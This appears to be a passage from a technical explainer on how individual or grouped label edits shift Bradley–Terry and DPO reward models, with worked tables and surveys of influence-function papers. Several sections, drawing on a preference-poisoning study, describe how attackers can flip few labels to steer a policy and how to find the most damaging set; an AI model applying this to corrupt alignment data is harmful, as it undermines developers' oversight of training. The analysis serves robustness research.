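The new loss is the old loss plus θᵀd. A flip therefore adds (1/n)θᵀd to the training objective, which changes the gradient by d/n whatever the parameters are and leaves the curvature the same everywhere. In terms of the bowl from the first section, it is a pure tilt. The estimated shift is

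−(1/n)H⁻¹d.

For a removal, the estimate is −(1/n)(1 − p)H⁻¹d. To first order, a flip therefore moves the model 1/(1 − p) times as far as a removal, which is 2 times as far if the model is undecided (p = 0.5) and 20 times as far if p = 0.95. A flip moves it farther because it both removes the comparison and adds its opposite. The removal contributes a fraction 1 − p of the gradient change, and the addition contributes the remaining p.

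This matters when a company has to decide whether to delete a bad label or correct it. Deleting a wrong label achieves a fraction 1 − p of the shift that correcting it would. If the model never fitted the label, with p = 0.1, deletion achieves 90% of that shift. If the model has come to agree with the label, with p = 0.95, deletion achieves only 5%. The second case could easily arise when fifty labels share the same mistake, because each helps the model fit the others.

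The same ratio shows how much harm a new labeling mistake can do. A correctly labeled comparison between an excellent response and a terrible one adds little information, but reversing the label changes the gradient by the full d.

Flipping a comparison leaves the Hessian unchanged, so the Newton step for a flip equals the influence estimate. The step is therefore additive, unlike the Newton step for removals. The only remaining error comes from changes in curvature as the parameters move.

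### Ten comparisons of two responses

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B ten times, and A wins eight. The only parameter is the score gap g, A's score minus B's, so d is +1 when A wins and −1 when B wins. With λ = 0, the gradient of the objective is σ(g) − 0.8. The minimiser is g = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, where the model gives A an 80% chance of winning. The Hessian there is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The formula predicts that flipping one of A's wins will shift the gap by −(1/10)/0.16 = −0.625. After the flip, A has seven wins and three losses, and the gap is ln(7/3) = 0.847, so the true shift is −0.539. The same method gives the other rows.

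| Edit | New record for A | Estimated shift in gap | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a win | 7–3 | −0.625 | −0.539 |
| Remove a win | 7–2 | −0.125 | −0.134 |
| Remove a loss | 8–1 | +0.5 | +0.693 |
| Flip a loss | 9–1 | +0.625 | +0.811 |

Removing a loss has about five times the effect of removing a win, because the model gave each loss a probability of 0.2. Flipping a win has an estimated five times the effect of removing it, but the actual ratio is four.

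The formula overestimates the effect of flipping a win and underestimates the effect of flipping a loss. The curvature σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) is greatest at g = 0 and falls as the gap widens. Flipping a win moves the gap towards zero, where the curvature is greater, so the gap changes less than the formula predicts. Flipping a loss widens the gap, which lowers the curvature, so the gap changes more than predicted. Removing a comparison also removes a tenth of the curvature, which makes the estimate too small whether the comparison was a win or a loss. For the removed win, this error nearly cancels the error from the changing curvature, but for the removed loss the two add up.

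The formula is more accurate for probabilities than for scores here. Since σ(g) has slope 0.16 at the minimiser, the estimated change in A's probability of winning after flipping a win is 0.16 × (−0.625) = −0.1, which is exact. The estimated changes for removing a win and a loss are −0.02 and +0.08, while the actual changes are −0.022 and +0.089. Both estimates are 10% too small. Each comparison has a leverage of 0.1, and dividing the estimates by one minus the leverage makes them exact. The arithmetic is this simple because the fitted probability is A's share of the wins, and a flip always changes that share by a tenth.

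### The same identity under DPO

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved the label-flip identity for DPO, and give the reward-model version in an appendix. They were studying attackers who flip labels to steer a policy towards a target. Their proof is for log-linear policies, in which π(A|x) is proportional to exp(θᵀφ(x, A)). The difference between the log-probabilities of two responses is then θᵀd, because the normalising constant cancels. If c is the same difference under the reference policy, the probability of the recorded label is

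p = σ(β(θᵀd − c)).

Each derivative with respect to θ now brings out a factor of β. The gradient is −β(1 − p)d, the curvature is β²p(1 − p)ddᵀ, and a flip changes the gradient of the loss by βd. A flip still changes the gradient 1/(1 − p) times as much as a removal.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor β(1 − p) in the influence of a comparison under DPO. In practice, the paper replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix to save computation, which discards information about how well other comparisons constrain each direction.

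Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β makes each flip weaker in gradient space, so an attacker may need more of them. But a smaller β doesn't always make the policy move less, because the effect depends on where most of the curvature comes from. If it comes from regularisation, the shift is roughly proportional to β. If it comes from the data, the curvature is proportional to β² and the shift to 1/β, so a smaller β moves the policy more.

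The ten comparisons show the second case. With λ = 0, DPO yields a policy for which β times the change in the log-odds of A over B from the reference is 1.386. If β = 0.1, the log-odds rise by 13.86, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Flipping one of A's wins reduces the multiplier to about 4,800. With β = 1, the same flip would reduce it from 4 to 2.33.

### Rewards that are not linear

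For a general reward model, such as a neural network trained end to end, the gradient ∇h(θ) of a comparison's margin h(θ) replaces d. The loss gradient is −(1 − p)∇h, and a flip changes it by ∇h, as Yang and colleagues show for both reward models and DPO. The estimated effect of a flip at θ̂ is therefore still 1/(1 − p) times that of a removal.

However, ∇h depends on θ, so the tilt is no longer the same everywhere. The curvature of the loss also gains a term:

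∇²ℓ = p(1 − p)∇h∇hᵀ − (1 − p)∇²h.

The extra term is largest for surprising labels, and it can make the curvature negative in some directions. Flipping a label changes the curvature by ∇²h, so the Newton step no longer equals the influence estimate. Yang and colleagues also warn that without convexity, a point where the edited objective has zero gradient may not be its global minimum.

Zhu and colleagues face a similar difficulty in bounding the error of a fitted reward. For linear rewards without regularisation, their bound shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. For non-linear rewards, the bound includes a term proportional to the largest possible second derivative of the reward, and more data does not shrink this term. They leave open whether a better bound exists.

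The linear formulas can still be useful for the final layer of a larger network. Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs to label, on two datasets and with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two methods that apply classical experimental design to the final layer gave the strongest and most stable results. This is evidence that the final layer's curvature helps identify informative comparisons, a less demanding task than predicting the result of an edit.

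### When one response always wins

If A wins all ten comparisons and λ = 0, the objective is −log σ(g), which keeps falling as g increases. Its slope, −(1 − σ(g)), approaches zero but never reaches it. The objective therefore has no finite minimiser at which to apply the implicit function theorem.

Ford found the general condition for a finite and unique minimiser in 1957, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026) recount in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. The condition applies when every response has its own score. If an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, a finite minimiser exists, and is unique up to a constant added to all the scores, exactly when there is a path along the arrows from any response to any other. With two responses, each must win at least once. With more, the condition fails if some group of responses wins every comparison against the rest,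 since raising the whole group's scores would always reduce the loss.

A linear reward model has the same problem if the data are separable, meaning that some θ gives every comparison a positive margin, because scaling up that θ reduces every loss. A dataset with fewer comparisons than features is always separable if the feature differences are linearly independent. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, contradictory labels usually prevent separability. But the weight on a rare feature can still grow without limit if the feature differs between the two responses in only ten comparisons and the response with more of it wins all ten, even if annotators disagree about everything else.

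DPO has the same weakness. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) shows that if one response is certain to win, the Bradley–Terry model makes the reward gap infinite, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability at any finite β. Fisch et al. expect this in typical datasets without extra regularisation, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and the policy may have billions of parameters.

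A positive λ restores the minimiser. With ten wins out of ten, the minimising gap g solves λg = 1 − σ(g). For λ = 0.1 the gap is about 1.63, and the model gives A an 84% chance of winning. The next table shows the effect of using a smaller λ and of flipping one of the ten wins.

| λ | Gap after ten wins | Gap after one flip | Estimated shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.24 | −0.42 | −0.39 |
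| 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.99 | −2.36 | −1.37 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 2.17 | −16.1 | −3.07 |

The original gap depends heavily on λ, because only the penalty stops it from growing. After the flip, the one lost comparison also limits the gap, which stays close to the unregularised value of ln 9 = 2.20 when λ is small. The estimate for λ = 0.001 is more than five times too large, because the formula assumes the objective stays as flat as it is at a gap of 5.25. The objective actually becomes much steeper as the gap shrinks towards zero. Flipping a confidently fitted label does have a large effect here, but the factor 1/(1 − p) can greatly exaggerate it.

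These gaps also depend on how one sets up the parameters. If A and B had separate scores and the penalty applied to both, λ = 0.1 would give a gap of about 2.13. The model could then create the gap by raising one score and lowering the other, which adds a smaller penalty than putting the whole gap into one parameter.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding the same constant to every score changes no margin, so no set of comparisons can determine the constant. Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that the constant can then even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model may score a poem at 3 and a piece of code for a different prompt at 5, but these comparisons alone give no reason to think the code is better.

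In a linear model, any feature that has the same value for both responses cancels out of d. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the comparison adds no curvature along the first feature. If the first feature cancels in every comparison, the Hessian has no inverse when λ = 0. Han and colleagues avoid this by fixing the sum of the scores at zero, and Shen and colleagues by leaving out the constant term. A positive λ also works. It sets the undetermined weight to zero, and no edit to the labels will then move that weight. Score gaps within a prompt are therefore the better measure of an edit's effect. Shen and colleagues also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, which can determine the relative level of the prompts' scores.

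The choice of pairs can affect the fitted scores even with unlimited labels. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) observe in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a Bradley–Terry reward model depends on the distribution of responses in its training data. A preference model that takes both responses as input essentially avoids this dependence because it learns a probability for each pair directly.

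If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. When each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score. Doubling the number of comparisons between A and B, while keeping the 80% figure, puts A's score 0.49 above B's, with C's halfway between them. Adding comparisons can create a ranking even though annotators' preferences haven't changed. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the extra comparisons would not change the scores in the limit of unlimited data.

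### Where comparisons are sparse

Much more often, comparisons do constrain a direction, but only weakly. Han and colleagues describe this with an electrical network in which each response is a junction and each comparison is a wire joining two responses, with conductance p(1 − p). Two junctions have a low effective resistance if many high-conductance paths connect them. Without regularisation, the matrix nH is the network's Laplacian, which relates voltages to currents. Substituting it into the flip formula shows that, to first order, flipping a comparison between two responses changes their score gap by the effective resistance between them.

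In the earlier example, ten wires of conductance 0.16 join A and B. Their total conductance is 1.6, so the effective resistance is 1/1.6 = 0.625, which is the estimated effect of a flip. Han and colleagues show that, under conditions that include a sufficiently well-connected network, the error in an estimated score gap is approximately normal with variance equal to the effective resistance. For these ten comparisons, that would give a standard error of √0.625 = 0.79. A wrong label can therefore move the score gap furthest for the pairs whose gap is least certain.

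Suppose A wins 80% of its comparisons with B, but the number of comparisons varies.

| Comparisons of A and B | Record after flipping a win | Estimated shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3–2 | −1.25 | −0.98 |
| 10 | 7–3 | −0.625 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 79–21 | −0.0625 | −0.061 |

The table leaves out the size of the rest of the dataset because the 1/n in the shift cancels the 1/n in the Hessian. If a company has 100,000 comparisons but only five connect A and B, even indirectly, flipping one of those five has the effect shown in the first row. The share of bad labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the damage they do.

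Indirect comparisons can also make a gap less sensitive to a flip. Han and colleagues rely on Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, by which adding a wire anywhere in a network never increases the resistance between two junctions. So adding comparisons never makes a gap more sensitive to a flip if the existing conductances stay the same. But new labels can change the fitted probabilities, which changes the conductances.

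Regularisation also limits the effect of sparse labels, but partly by making the model underfit them. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, λ = 0.0001, and a feature that differs between the responses in only ten comparisons, by 1 each time. The response with the feature wins eight of the ten, and no other features play a part in them. The penalty contributes nλ = 10 to the curvature along this feature, while the ten labels contribute at most 2.5. The fitted gap is therefore 0.24, compared with 1.386 without the penalty. Flipping a win lowers the gap by only 0.08, but the model gives the favoured response a 56% chance of winning when annotators chose it 80% of the time. The same penalty would hardly affect a feature that varied in all 100,000 comparisons.

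Zhu and colleagues show why weakly constrained directions matter for later training. Their bound measures the error in θ̂ with a norm that gives little weight to directions in which the compared responses rarely differ, so it allows large errors there. They construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 reward on average, however large the number of comparisons n. A more cautious method that lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered responses has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

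A lopsided comparison adds little curvature, so counting comparisons is not enough to find these directions. If A beats B in 99 comparisons out of 100, the total conductance is 100 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99, less than the 1.6 from ten comparisons that split 8–2. Flipping one of the 99 wins reduces the gap by 0.70, more than flipping one of the eight wins does.

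## Why can near-certain preferences make other predictions unstable?

If A wins 99 of 100 comparisons with C, flipping one win lowers A's predicted chance of beating C from 0.99 to 0.98, a change that anyone checking that prediction would probably miss. The same flip can change the prediction for A against another response, B, by much more. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) worked out when this happens in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*.

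### How two preferences determine a third

Suppose annotators have compared response A with C, and C with B, but never A with B. A model that gives each response a score still predicts how A compares with B, because the score gap from A to B is the gap from A to C plus the gap from C to B.

Write u for P(A over C), v for P(C over B) and w for P(A over B). Xu and Kankanhalli consider any model in which the probability is a smooth, strictly increasing function g of the score gap, with g rising from 0 to 1 and g(−t) = 1 − g(t). Converting u and v to gaps, adding them and converting back gives

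w = g(g⁻¹(u) + g⁻¹(v)).

People's preferences can break this rule by forming a cycle, but a model with one score per response always obeys it.

In the Bradley–Terry model g is σ, and its inverse is the log-odds, log[u/(1 − u)]. Adding log-odds multiplies odds, so

w = uv / [uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)].

Differentiating with respect to u, with v fixed, gives

∂w/∂u = w(1 − w) / [u(1 − u)] = v(1 − v) / [uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)]².

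The middle expression is the slope of σ at the gap between A and B, divided by its slope at the gap between A and C. When u is near 1, the second slope is almost zero, so a tiny change in u corresponds to a large change in the gap between A and C. If A and B are closely matched, w also changes a lot.

At u = 0.99 and v = 0.02, the derivative is about 22. At u = 0.99 and v = 0.98, it is only 0.02, although the probabilities are just as extreme. With v = 0.02, B also beats C nearly every time, so A and B are two strong responses that annotators have compared only with a weak one. The model's prediction for A against B then depends on the difference between their two large gaps over C. With v = 0.98, A nearly always beats C and C nearly always beats B, so A is almost certain to beat B, and a small change in u barely changes that prediction.

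Xu and Kankanhalli call w M-sensitive to u wherever the size of this derivative exceeds M. Their first theorem is that, however large M is, w is M-sensitive to u for some probabilities near 0 or 1. The proof picks a v to suit each u, which keeps A and B closely matched as u approaches 1. (The theorem's wording implies that a single v works for every u above some threshold. That is true of Bradley–Terry but not of every g they allow. If g is the distribution function of a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the derivative tends to 1 when v stays fixed.)

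For Bradley–Terry, the derivative approaches (1 − v)/v as u approaches 1, so it can exceed M there only if v is below 1/(1 + M). It can also exceed M in a mirror-image region, where u is near 0 and v is near 1. The two regions together cover 7.4% of all possible pairs (u, v) for M = 2 and 0.3% for M = 10, according to Xu and Kankanhalli's area formula. They consider such areas too large to neglect. But the formula counts every pair equally, and pairs in real datasets may fall in these regions more or less often.

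### The same changes in log-odds

In Xu and Kankanhalli's main example, a dataset specifies u = 0.99 and v = 0.02. Two models learn v exactly but miss u by about 1%, because of random variation or different settings in training. One learns u = 0.9801 and the other learns u = 0.9999.

| P(A over C) | Odds | Log-odds, A over C | Log-odds, C over B | Sum | P(A over B) | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
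| 0.9801 | 49 to 1 | 3.90 | −3.89 | 0.01 | 0.501 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | −3.89 | 0.70 | 0.669 | 22.4 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.21 | −3.89 | 5.32 | 0.995 | 48.5 |

The 0.995 in the last row is recomputed from the paper's formula. The paper prints 0.96, and later 0.95, but the conference poster by Xu and Kankanhalli has 0.9951.

So two models that differ by 2 percentage points on A and C differ by almost 50 on A and B. In log-odds, however, the changes add without being magnified. Raising the probability that A beats C from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the log-odds by 4.6, as much as going from 0.5 to 0.99, and cuts C's chance of winning to a hundredth of what it was. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9801 reduces the log-odds by 0.70, which roughly halves the odds. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* recommends log-odds for comparing proportions because a rise of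 0.05 is barely relevant at 0.5, large at 0.05 and impossible above 0.95.

The two errors are also not equally likely to arise in training. If A has won 99 of 100 comparisons with C, that record is 37 times as likely under a win probability of 0.99 as under 0.9999, but only 1.4 times as likely as under 0.9801. A model that fits the labels well could easily end up at 0.98, but it is much less likely to end up at 0.9999 unless A happens to have won every time.

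A large derivative is therefore weak evidence that a model is unstable. Whether w is reliable depends on how accurately the labels determine the score gaps.

### How much one label matters

If A wins a share p of m comparisons, the variance of that share is about p(1 − p)/m. The log-odds has slope 1/[p(1 − p)], so its standard error is about

1/√(m p(1 − p)).

*Diagnostic test accuracy meta-analysis based on an exact within-study variance calculation method* (Dabi and Negeri, 2026) derives this formula for medical tests, where p is the share of patients a test classifies correctly. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.2 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 1.0 at p = 0.99. About 2,500 comparisons at p = 0.99 would give the same standard error as 100 at p = 0.5.

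Suppose A has beaten C in 99 of 100 comparisons, and B has beaten C in 98 of 100. These counts give the probabilities in Xu and Kankanhalli's dataset. The next table shows the effect of one flipped label without regularisation.

| Edit | A's record against C | P(A over C) | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–1 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Flip one of A's wins | 98–2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Flip A's only loss | 100–0 | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |

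In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, one loss in 200 labels is enough to produce the lower of the two predictions. (Their derivative estimates a fall of 22.4 × 0.01 = 0.22, while the actual fall is 0.17.) Changing that loss to a win makes the data separable, and a model trained on those labels could predict 0.9999 or higher, depending on when training stopped.

The comparison between A and B is more uncertain than the comparison of either with C. In the electrical network that Han and colleagues use, the two sets of comparisons are resistors in series, so their variances add. This gives a variance of 1.01 + 0.51 = 1.52 and a standard error of 1.23. A rough 95% interval for A's chance of beating B runs from 0.15 to 0.96. Even this interval may be too optimistic, since *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis* found that intervals based on log-odds contain the true value far too rarely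 when a proportion is close to 1.

A few direct comparisons make the prediction much more stable. If annotators compare A with B nine times and A wins six, those nine labels carry about three times as much information about the gap between A and B as the 200 comparisons with C. Flipping one of A's wins over C then lowers A's predicted chance of beating B from 0.67 to 0.62, rather than to 0.50.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) reach similar advice with a different argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Their bound on the error in a score gap, for neural networks that take fixed text features as input, contains the factor 1/[p(1 − p)], and they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The drawback is that annotators find close pairs harder to judge. Sun and colleagues assume this in their model and calculate that more varied responses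 would raise the share of correct labels.

### Shared features and regularisation

The example with A, B and C assumes that each response has its own score and is compared many times. This fits Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, quite well. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models there. In data for reward models, by contrast, annotators typically compare each response only once, so no C has been compared with both A and B a hundred times. The model has to infer the difference between A's and B's scores from features they share with other responses.

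The gaps still add, but u and v no longer vary independently, because an edit changes feature weights that affect every gap. Xu and Kankanhalli's derivative holds v fixed, which an edit usually would not do. Suppose a single feature accounts for all the gaps between A, B and C. Raising u from 0.99 to 0.9999 requires doubling that feature's weight, which also doubles B's lead over C. A's chance of beating B therefore rises from 0.67 to only 0.80, whereas it would rise to 0.995 if v stayed fixed.

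Sharing gives no such protection if A and B differ in a feature that varies only in lopsided comparisons, because those comparisons barely constrain the feature's weight. Many close comparisons involving the same feature, even on unrelated prompts, would restore the protection.

Regularisation has the most effect where the labels are nearly unanimous. With a separate score for each of the three responses, 200 comparisons and λ = 0.001, the model initially gives A a 0.63 probability of beating B. Flipping A's only loss to C raises this probability to 0.83, whereas without regularisation it would rise to 1. Flipping one of A's wins still lowers it to 0.50, because A and B then have identical records against C. The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly here, as the model gives A a 0.987 probability of beating C when annotators chose A 99% of the time.

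Medical statisticians use a similar remedy. Dabi and Negeri note that when a count is zero, analysts usually add 0.5 to each count, which keeps the log-odds finite. *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis* found that a correction of 0.5 also fixed the intervals near 0 and 1.

Some researchers have built restraints of this kind into reward models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a regularisation term that keeps the best-fitting probability from being exactly 0 or 1. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) push the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero, which limits abnormally large ones. They aimed to make reward models generalise better to unseen inputs, which is a broader problem than the effect of a few labels.

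### Experiments on trained models

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this sensitivity in language models. They generated questions asking which of two animals (a dog, a cat or a bird) the model preferred. For every ordering of the three animals, they made datasets in which the first beat the second 99% of the time and the second beat the third at a rate varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. No example compared the first with the third. They used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with three random seeds, then asked each trained model for its preference 200 times.

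The first animal's rate of winning against the third went from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B, another language model, behaved similarly. The effect was weaker when the first animal beat the second only half the time, and the unseen preference then changed roughly in proportion to the second animal's rate of winning against the third.

The formula predicts both this contrast and where the swing should occur. If the first animal beats the second 99% of the time, its chance of beating the third should rise from 0% to 84% as the second animal's chance of beating the third goes from 0% to 5%, and then climb slowly. Nearly all the change should happen in the first step of the experiment. Xu and Kankanhalli report that some large changes occurred outside the sensitive regions, and suggest that existing biases in the language models and difficulties in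 optimisation may explain them. The experiments show that strong preferences in the data can make unseen preferences erratic, but they don't confirm the size or location of the effect that the formula predicts.

Two public reward models differed widely in how often they made near-certain predictions on the 8,552 test comparisons in HH-RLHF. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave the annotator's choice a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of them, while a much smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in 2%. Nemotron also gave the annotator's choice a probability below 0.05 in 14% of the comparisons. The frequency of extreme predictions therefore depends heavily on how widely a model spreads its scores, and it can't be taken as a measure of how much people agree.

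In Xu and Kankanhalli's last test, a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. One reply asks why the user wants to know, and Nemotron gave it a 0.9993 chance of beating a long harmful answer. When Xu and Kankanhalli added a sentence in which the assistant says it is not sure it wants to tell, the chance fell to 0.982. Against a shorter harmful answer, the same addition lowered the reply's chance from 0.95 to 0.44.

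This failure is real, but it came from the added sentence, which lowered the reply's score by about 3.3. The long answer did not cause it, because a reward model scores each reply from its own text. The comparison with the long answer hid the drop because both probabilities were close to 1. It would make sense to address the sensitivity to wording directly. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of performance on reworded inputs in one hard subset of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

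### Longer rankings and weaker preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli recommend collecting rankings of three or more responses where the cost allows. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such rankings by treating each one as a series of choices. At each step, the probability that a remaining response is chosen next is proportional to the exponential of its score. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that, for every M above 1, the M-sensitive region is smaller for rankings of three or more responses than for pairs.

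However, the proof compares different quantities. For pairs, the region consists of probabilities that one response beats another, while for longer rankings it consists of probabilities of entire rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that A ranks above B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for their two scores, so the two models make equally sensitive predictions about A and B when the scores are the same. Longer rankings may still help because anyone who ranks A, B and C has compared A with B directly.

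They also advise developers to weigh modelling dominant preferences faithfully, which makes other predictions less stable, against weakening those preferences to gain stability. They suggest that faithful modelling may suit a model used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while weakening the preferences may suit a general-purpose model. A larger λ is one way to weaken them. Extra labels on closely matched responses avoid part of the trade-off, since they make estimates of the uncertain gaps more precise without changing the strong preferences.

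## How many comparisons must change before a ranking changes?

Every edit so far has involved a single comparison. The company in the first section has fifty wrong labels, and it also wants to know whether changing some other fifty of its 100,000 comparisons could reverse a ranking it relies on. Adding up the influences of the comparisons in a set gives an estimate of the set's effect. This method often identifies the sets that matter, but its estimates can be far from the true size of the effect, and it sometimes misses an important set.

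### Adding up single influences

Let T be a set of training examples, and write Iᵢ for the influence of example i on a quantity f, such as the gap between two scores. To first order, removing the whole set changes f by

−(1/n) Σ Iᵢ, summing over the examples in T.

Every Iᵢ uses the Hessian of the full dataset, but each removal reduces the curvature, so later removals have more effect than the formula assumes. In the earlier record, A beats B in eight of ten comparisons, which gives a score gap of 1.386 without regularisation.

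| Wins removed | Record left | Summed estimate | Actual change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–2 | −0.125 | −0.134 |
| 4 | 4–2 | −0.5 | −0.693 |
| 6 | 2–2 | −0.75 | −1.386 |
| 7 | 1–2 | −0.875 | −2.079 |

Removing seven of A's eight wins puts B ahead. The summed estimates imply that even removing all eight would not, because their total effect of −1.0 is too small to close the gap. Flipping labels takes fewer edits. Three flips produce a tie, and a fourth puts B ahead.

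The shortfall depends on leverage, the share of the curvature that an example supplies in its own direction. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) proves that removing k identical examples, each with leverage h, gives a Newton step equal to the summed estimate divided by 1 − kh. Here h is 0.1, so the summed estimate is 90% of the Newton step for one win and only 30% for seven.

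Adding up the exact effects of single removals can still greatly understate the effect of removing the comparisons together. Suppose A wins all ten comparisons and λ = 0.001, which makes the gap about 5.25. Removing one win and retraining lowers the gap by only 0.09, because the other nine wins still support a large gap. Ten such effects add up to 0.9, but removing all ten wins lowers the gap by the full 5.25. The company's fifty labels could behave like this if they share one mistake, and the sum of their separate effects would then be too small to raise concern.

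### How well the sums do on real data

Koh and colleagues expected the method to fail for large groups and tried to make it fail. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. In most groups, the examples had something in common, such as a shared feature value, membership in the same cluster, or a large estimated influence on the same test example.

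When Koh and colleagues retrained without each group, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The groups with the largest estimates nearly always had the largest effects. The estimated sizes were much less reliable and usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. Estimates of the effect of adding a group, rather than removing it, tend to be too large. The group's Newton step came much closer to the actual effects.

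Nothing guarantees such a high correlation. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the summed estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. In another construction, the divisor 1 − kh varied so much between groups that a group with a small estimate could have a large effect. They left open why the correlation is high on real datasets.

They also tested the estimate on naturally occurring groups. In MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair. When all of one worker's examples were removed, the actual change in test loss correlated with the estimated change at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. A company that buys preference data could run the same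 check on its annotators to find out whose labels affect the reward model most.

### Allowing for overlap

Two papers from 2026 try to correct the sum for interactions between examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the usual estimate δ of the parameter shift but expand f to second order, which adds the term

½ δᵀH_f δ,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Since δ is a sum over the removed examples, this term splits into one contribution from each pair. For a typical loss, the contribution is positive when both examples push the model in similar directions and negative when they push in opposite ones.

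Heo and colleagues tested the correction by retraining without groups of similar examples, on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. The rank correlation of the plain sum was high on some combinations and close to zero on others. The correction improved it on all six, by up to 0.67. They also used both versions to pick 13,534 examples from about 270,000 for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the model scored 66.9 with examples picked using the correction, 63.0 with random examples and 57.3 with examples picked using the plain sum, which favours examples that resemble one another.

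This correction would not help with the ten comparisons above. In a linear model a score gap is a linear function of θ, so H_f and the extra term are both zero. The error there is in the parameter shift itself, which *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) addresses. The method splits a group into clusters of examples with similar effects and gives each cluster its own weight, chosen to account for the curvature lost when the group is removed. In a logistic regression on the dog-and-fish images, with a random 30% of the data removed, two weights explained the effects better than one weight for the whole group (an R² of 0.945 against 0.891). Choi and colleagues measured this against a modified objective that keeps the model close to its original outputs and parameters, so the result is not evidence that the method agrees with full retraining.

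### Searching for the worst set

In all of these tests, someone chose the group first. The company's other question is which group of a given size is the most damaging. Economists have a similar worry about published findings, and *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposes a way to check them. It defines the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest change in f that dropping at most a fraction α of the data can cause. Computing it exactly means trying every set, and the company's data contain about 10^185 sets of fifty.

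Their Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation replaces the actual effect of each set with the summed estimate. Finding the worst set is then a matter of sorting. For a ranking in which A leads B, the steps are:

1. Fit the model to all the data, and let f be A's score minus B's.
2. Compute the influence of every comparison on f, which requires H⁻¹∇f only once.
3. Sort the comparisons and select those with the largest positive influence, up to the allowed number αn. By the estimate, removing these lowers A's lead the most.
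4. Add up the selected influences and divide by n. If the result exceeds A's lead, the estimate predicts that B will overtake A.
5. Refit the model without the selected comparisons and see whether B is ahead.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to credit reduced business profits by 4.55 dollars a fortnight (standard error 5.88). The method predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimated effect by 4.95 dollars, and a refit without that household gave an effect of +0.4. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 (standard error 2.55), a statistically significant increase in profits.

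They also show that, to first order, the largest change in f from dropping a fraction α of the data is the standard error of f, times √n, times a factor that depends on how unevenly influence is spread over the data. If the influences follow a normal distribution, this factor is 0.0266 for α = 1%, so dropping the worst 1% can move f by about 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 data points and about 27 with a million. A highly significant finding can therefore depend on 1% of the data, even if the model is correct and the data contain no gross errors. More data of the same kind shrinks the standard error but doesn't protect against losing the worst 1%, because that 1% then contains more data points.

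### Why only a positive finding is certain

If B is ahead after the refit in step 5, removing the selected set is enough to reverse the ranking, however crude the estimate used to find it. If A is still ahead, removing another set of the same size might have reversed the ranking, because sorting finds the set with the largest estimated effect, which may not be the set with the largest actual effect.

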